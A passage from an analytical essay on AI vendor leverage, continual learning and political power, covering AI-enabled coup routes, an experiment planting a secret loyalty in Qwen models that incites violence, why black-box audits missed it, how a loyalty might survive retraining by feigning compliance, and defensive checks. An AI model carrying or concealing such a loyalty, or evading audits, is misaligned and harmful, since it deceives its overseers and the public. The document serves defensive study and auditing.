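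Later events support his wider view that large customers have power. On 1 September, less than three months after the launch, Anthropic announced that customers would be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and offered eligible customers zero data retention until the system was ready. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every U.S. bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Warnings of misuse would go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic would have to read them (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had announced a competing way to monitor its models without keeping customers' data. By 23 November, customers of Anthropic could keep their prompts and answers on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's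 *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

Dinneen and Vagle had cited the original policy as evidence that a vendor with an unmatched model can change its data terms. Anthropic reversed the policy within a week of their article. Elm could not have achieved this alone, but it might benefit from what the banks negotiated. The policy concerned storing data for safety monitoring, and Anthropic said that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Customers might be more willing to compromise for a model that improved every week than they were over monitoring.

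### Four ways to hold a model

Elm and Ash both use frozen models today. The table compares their positions with what would happen if the same models could learn.

| Model | Who can change it | What leaving costs | What the vendor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, held by the vendor (Elm now) | The vendor | $600,000 in the example | Whatever the contract lets it store and study |
| Frozen, held by the customer (Ash now) | The customer | Testing a new model and training a new adapter, when the customer chooses | Only what the customer sends it |
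| Learning, held by the vendor | The customer through daily use; the vendor through its learning rules, resets and new versions | Up to $2.1 million | Potentially whatever the model learns, even if the vendor stores no text |
| Learning, held by the customer | The customer | Possibly as much lost skill, but nobody can force the move | Only what the customer sends it |

If Elm's hosted model began to learn on the job, its vendor would lose a little control over updates. The model could get better at claims without a new version, so a threat to withhold the next one would be less serious. But losing access would become much more serious, because Elm would lose everything the model had learned as well as the model itself. The vendor would also choose what the model learned from and how quickly, and could reset it. On balance, learning on the job would probably strengthen the vendor's position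 with a customer that rents its model.

A forced retirement would also give the vendor more leverage than it does now. With frozen models, moving to a rival costs Elm only $200,000 more than upgrading with the same vendor, so the vendor can charge about 3% extra. Suppose the vendor can transfer Elm's learned skill to its own next model but not to a rival's. Upgrading still costs $400,000, but leaving costs $2.1 million, so the vendor can charge about $567,000 a year extra, or 28%. If the vendor can't transfer the skill either, Elm loses $1.5 million whether it upgrades or leaves, and the extra charge stays at about 3%. Vendors would therefore have a strong reason to make learning carry over between their own models and little reason to make it transferable to rivals' models.

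A law letting customers download their learned adapters might not help them much if they can't also use the base model. Elm would gain more from a right to export the claims, corrections and test results the model learned from, in a form another model could use.

Learning on the job would mostly make Ash less dependent on vendors, because Ash could wait longer before moving to a newer base model. Ash might still lose skill when it moved, but no vendor could demand higher fees by threatening to withdraw the old model.

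### How close is continual learning?

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called continual learning at the scale of leading models "pretty far by AI timelines". Research has moved quickly since then, though much of the progress has come from improving the notes that models keep. By early December, no vendor had released a general-purpose model that updates itself.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, defines continual learning broadly enough to include updating the records stored around a frozen model. A company could therefore announce continual learning when it had only improved how its product keeps records. Customers could in principle take those records to another vendor, so this kind of learning wouldn't create the lock-in that Patel describes.

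*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested a frozen model that turned feedback into short written lessons and looked them up later. In one experiment, showing the model the right solution after each failure raised its success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The paper's practical reason for leaving the weights alone is that every change to them requires a new round of evaluation and safety tests.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested a small open model on 109 tasks in four settings, including fixing bugs in one software project and repairing queries to one database. It scored the model on each task before the model learned from that task, so the scores show whether earlier experience helped.

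Without any learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Putting its earlier attempts into the prompt raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. The prompt alone achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, and a customer could take the attempts stored in it to another vendor.

With old attempts in the prompt, the model often skipped checks on the new task. An insurer's model might similarly treat a new leak like the last one without examining the photograph. Updating the weights did restore some of this checking, while the model still used the old attempts.

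These results may understate what learning in the weights could do. The model was small, and each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks. An employee's experience over several years wouldn't fit in a prompt, and none of the four settings tested the kind of skill that Patel's saxophone students were trying to learn. On the other hand, the model learned by comparing 16 parallel attempts at each task, with the setting reset for each, and Elm can't settle a real claim 16 times to see which decision turns out best.

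Fallah and colleagues worked on that problem by giving their system each situation only once. On one task involving an adversary, weight updates carried over to later situations better than lessons in the prompt and caused less forgetting. So it isn't yet clear from the research which method is better in general. Google's sleep method, which moves lessons into the weights offline, may eventually combine the two.

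### Testing a model that keeps changing

Test results for Elm's frozen model usually stay valid until the next version, but a learning model could behave differently the next morning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that passes a test by refusing to write malicious software. After release, users often object to its refusals, usually for honest reasons, and the model learns that giving in pleases them. Over thousands of sessions it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. Learning changes the same weights that make the model refuse, so nothing automatically protects them.

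Wilf-Townsend imagines a similar problem in insurance. A developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate again. The agent caused the change but may not know how to detect it. A vendor could blame its customer for what the model learned, even if the vendor designed how the model learns.

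Slow changes would be especially hard for Elm to notice. If its model's accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points a day, the daily change would be far smaller than the typical chance error of 0.9 points on a test of 1,000 claims, but after a year the model would have lost 7.3 points. Elm would have to compare each result with that of the model it first approved, not just with the previous day's.

Learning in nightly steps would make testing easier. The vendor could collect the day's lessons, update the weights overnight, and save each result as a numbered version. Elm could test a copy with learning switched off, so the model didn't learn the test answers. It could also return to an earlier version if necessary. But a vendor with 1,000 such customers would produce 365,000 versions a year. The vendor could run automatic tests on all of them, but expert testers couldn't examine each one the way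 they examine a new model today.

Regulators have the same difficulty. Europe's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend points out that this measure becomes less reliable if a model can gain abilities after its release. Regulators would learn from pre-release safety tests only what the model was like on its first day. The Oxford group suggests limits on how far a model may drift before it must be retested, and logs of what it has learned. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many methods for making models behave safely assume a single base model that stays the same, so these methods would have to change too.

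Patel prefers monthly or quarterly inspections to one large test before release, and he thinks it would be a mistake to lock in safety rules now. The inspections make sense, but his call to wait is less convincing because the general-purpose models on sale are still frozen, and lawmakers could write a rule requiring new tests once a model has changed by a certain amount.

Separate learning would at least make models less alike. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today, all trained on roughly the same data, and expects them to diverge as they gain different experience. A bad lesson might then affect a single insurer instead of hundreds. But it would be harder to fix, because a vendor couldn't restore one old version for everyone without erasing what each customer's model had learned since.

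Monitoring could also conflict with privacy. To find out what Elm's model had learned, an inspector might have to examine weights that contain information about claimants. A company that held its own weights could prevent its vendor from seeing them or running safety tests on them. If Ash's model slowly learned to refuse valid claims from one neighborhood, Ash might be the only one able to notice.

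## Can leverage over customers become political power?

An insurer whose model treated one neighborhood unfairly would do real harm, but residents could still complain to a regulator, sue, or vote for stricter laws. Political power can take away even those remedies, because it is power over what officials, soldiers and voters can do. A vendor that overcharges Elm by $200,000 a year doesn't have this power, and overcharging ten thousand other companies would give it little beyond the money to lobby, which every rich industry has. To gain more, the vendor would need the institutions that govern people to depend on its models, and a way to exploit that dependence before anyone stopped it.

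### From high prices to power over a state

Suppose a national benefits office uses a rented model to decide a million claims a year. The vendor's chief executive dislikes how one region votes, and arranges for the next version to treat its residents a little more harshly. If 100,000 of the claims come from that region and the model wrongly refuses an extra 2% of them, 2,000 households lose money they are owed. The office's overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice in a test of 1,000 claims like Elm's.

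This gives the vendor power only if the office lets the model decide claims rather than just draft letters. The change also has to go unnoticed, because a court or a minister would stop an open attempt. A vendor wouldn't need secrecy if no authority were strong enough to stop it, but governments can treat a vendor harshly if it openly refuses them. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over two contract limits, and an appeals court upheld one of the two designations that followed.

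A lack of substitutes matters most when a vendor makes threats. If this vendor demanded a new law and threatened to switch off the benefits office's model, the office's best defense would be another model ready to take over. A spare model wouldn't protect the office from a hidden change to the first unless someone compared the two models' decisions, because the office wouldn't otherwise know it had a reason to switch.

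### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The three routes they describe all assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They wrote that these abilities were far beyond the systems of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, but armies still depend on human soldiers.

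One route to political power is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. Anyone who seizes power illegally today needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers and civil servants can refuse. If obedient AI systems did their jobs, the leader wouldn't need their cooperation. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which takes priority when they conflict.

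Such a workforce doesn't have to be frozen. A leader might get obedience from hidden instructions, and a state with good engineers could train it into an open model without a vendor. Central retraining would make this easier, because one training run could set the loyalty of every robot. But a vendor that controls training can also obstruct a leader, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it kept its two limits on Claude. Freezing might help the leader a little, since a robot that kept learning could pick up other habits from the people around it.

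Another route is exclusive access, in which the leaders of an AI project, or officials who control it, keep a much stronger model for themselves and use it to plan, design weapons or break into military systems. Freezing customers' models wouldn't prevent this, because the group doesn't need customers. It must, however, be among the few who can train the best models. A mild form of exclusive access already exists, since Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model only to a small number of trusted partners. That isn't a coup risk by itself, but Forethought warns that a company whose AI does its research could turn a modest lead into a huge one.

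The remaining route is a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition in a model to serve one person or group. A chief executive could order a company's AI researchers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, until secretly loyal systems were running part of an army. Central retraining matters most for this route because a plotter could corrupt a model used by a thousand offices by altering one version and getting it through testing, whereas corrupting a thousand officials would mean approaching each of them, and any one might report it.

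### Can anyone detect a secret loyalty?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help the politician. Otherwise, they were meant to behave like ordinary assistants.

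The training worked fairly well. At every size, the behavior appeared about 70% of the time in new conversations designed to trigger it. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time when the user's views didn't fit, and at most 1% of the time when they favored a different politician.

In the auditing tests, the auditor only conversed with the models and did not examine their weights, which is the position most customers are in. The auditor tried five ways of questioning each model and collected 30 answers for each. The auditor found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name as well, between 0% and 17% of the answers revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and the technique.

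Lamerton and Roger call these rates low, but an auditor may need only one clear answer. Once the auditor had the name, direct questioning produced at least three revealing answers out of 30 from each of the three main models, and none from the original models, which had no loyalty training. This is less encouraging because the researchers checked the answers by hand, knowing exactly what to look for. Also, when they mixed the loyalty training with far more ordinary conversation, the same questions produced at most one revealing answer in 30.

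They also used an AI auditor that makes up scenarios and holds whole conversations. It couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until it had both the politician's identity and the trigger. Even then, it was prone to false alarms. The three main models showed the behavior in 40% to 50% of its conversations, but the smallest untrained model gave similar-looking answers in 70%.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying 100 random examples looked. When one-eighth of the data was meant to instill the loyalty, five of the seven worst-rated examples came from that part. When the share was about 3%, one of the three worst-rated examples did. Picking at random would do much worse, but these counts are tiny. In the first case, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 examples meant to instill the loyalty, so the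 check probably gave its worst rating to fewer than half of them.

These models were small and their loyalty was crude. A real plotter would probably want something subtler than incitement to violence, such as the skewed benefits decisions, and we don't know whether that would be harder to install or detect. Testing a model's internals may work better than conversing with it. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity exposed a planted trigger, though it isn't clear that this would work against someone trying to defeat it.

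Nobody has publicly shown that a vendor planted a secret loyalty in a product. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, mentions a released model, Grok 4, that systematically consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. Observers noticed the behavior quickly, but someone planting a loyalty on purpose would try to make the signs harder to see.

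### Would later learning remove the loyalty?

Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, points out that a secret loyalty has to survive any later training. If someone inserts it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the last three months might remove it. The plotter would have to make the model resist change, for instance by having it pretend to go along with its trainers. Inserting the loyalty at the end of training would be easier, but vendors keep training and updating their models after release, so the plotter can't count on any round of training being the last.

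Retraining is therefore a risk for anyone who has used it to hide something in a model's weights, such as a loyalty, because further training may weaken or remove it. Freezing the weights prevents this between versions, and a customer who pins a version for safety also keeps any loyalty hidden in it.

Some evidence suggests that further training wouldn't remove a planted trigger. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which such triggers survived safety training. Training meant to bring out the bad behavior and correct it could instead teach the model to hide it. But experts planned that training, and we still don't know what months of ordinary use would do.

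Forgetting might help, since a behavior that the model rarely uses could fade as its weights change. But the coding assistant in the Oxford group's example loses its refusals because users see them and object. Users can't object to a behavior they never see, so daily use may do little to remove it. Outsiders could also try to plant behaviors in a learning model through the conversations it learns from.

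### Banerjee's case that defenders have the advantage

Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years. He thinks a plotter would wait until AI can do AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. But he argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops goals during training that no one intended.

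Someone has to plant a secret loyalty in a model, and firing or prosecuting that person makes the next attempt much harder. The culprit would probably use an AI system to do the technical work and would have to instruct it in something close to plain language. A company could therefore search its employees' conversations with its AI systems for such instructions. Defenders could also build models with secret loyalties themselves to learn what the tampering looks like, though Banerjee calls this a weak claim.

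But the people he fears most include AI companies' own leaders, who he says can bypass security and monitoring. Searching the logs won't catch a chief executive who can delete them. This method works against a rogue engineer, but it works against executives only if someone outside the company holds the records.

Banerjee also argues that the list of people a model might secretly serve is short. He counts about 25 high-priority names, mostly senior officials and AI executives, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list covers every insider with access to training. The experiment gives this some support, since questioning began to work only when the auditor had the right name. But the auditor also has to guess what sets the loyalty off. Suppose there are 40 plausible situations and each combination takes 20 automated conversations:

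25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000

A government could probably afford that for each major version of a model it relied on. With 2,000 names, the number rises to 1.6 million. The plotter may also have picked a situation that isn't among the 40. Lamerton and Roger think an exhaustive search would cost too much even for a moderately broad list, so auditors would have to start with the most dangerous combinations.

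### When a government acts through the vendor

A government can also use a vendor's hold over its customers. On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was meant for defending computer systems.

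The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access to Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

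Both grounds stretched the existing rules. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the technology or source code. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

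Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order or its reasons. An official did confirm to Bloomberg Government that the order had come from Commerce. The concern was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including one from a Chinese company, and said they could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did little to keep the capability from anyone.

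On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. The restored model had a new filter, which Anthropic had developed in close collaboration with the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. The order restricting access to the model therefore also led to a change in how it behaved for all users.

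Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few institutions could have come to depend on it. The same order could do much more damage to a foreign tax office that had used a model for two years. The US government would then be exercising political power over another country through a company's servers.

The June order worked by controlling access, so it would have taken effect just as fast on a hosted model that learned every day. Copies that customers had downloaded would have kept running.

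### What would help?

Forethought recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties, and independent auditors could check each version before an important institution uses it. If the version is frozen, the result stays valid until the vendor replaces it. But an auditor who can only talk to the model would probably miss a loyalty like the one in the experiment. Auditors would need the weights and the training data, which vendors guard closely. They would also need to check hidden instructions and confirm that the version in use is the one they approved. The benefits office could most easily ensure that it is using the approved version by running that copy on its own computers.

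Records of training data are promising, given how much better the data check did in the experiment. But a plotter inside the company would leave out the incriminating data. To prevent this, the training system would have to log everything it used as it ran, somewhere the company's leaders couldn't edit it. Even a complete log might not be enough. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which innocent-looking data passed hidden traits from one model to another.

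Buying from several vendors looks like the strongest of the three checks. Banerjee argues that a plotter who corrupts one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its competitors', so Claude, Gemini and GPT could check each other's work. Models from different vendors make many of the same ordinary mistakes, but they shouldn't share a deliberately planted loyalty unless the plotter tampered with public web pages that all the vendors train on.

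How a government uses the different models matters as much as how many it buys. Suppose each of three vendors independently has a 2% chance of selling a corrupted model. If three ministries each pick a different vendor, the chance that at least one ministry has a corrupted model is:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

That chance is higher than with a single vendor, though the damage would be limited to one ministry. If all three models decide the same cases and the majority wins, a plotter would have to control two of them, which has only about a 0.12% chance of happening. A government whose departments each bought their own AI, as many companies' departments do, would get little of this benefit.

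The benefits office could have a second vendor's model check a random 5% of claims instead of paying for every decision three times. The sample would include about 5,000 claims from the region the chief executive dislikes. If the two models normally disagree on 8% of claims, the office would expect about 400 disagreements there, give or take 19. The extra refusals would add about 100, which would stand out if anyone sorted the disagreements by region.

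This depends on having a second model good enough to do the checking. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, and a much weaker model might not recognize a subtle distortion. Using three American vendors also wouldn't protect a foreign government from an order like the one in June, because Commerce could send all three the same letter. That government would want at least one model it could run on its own computers.
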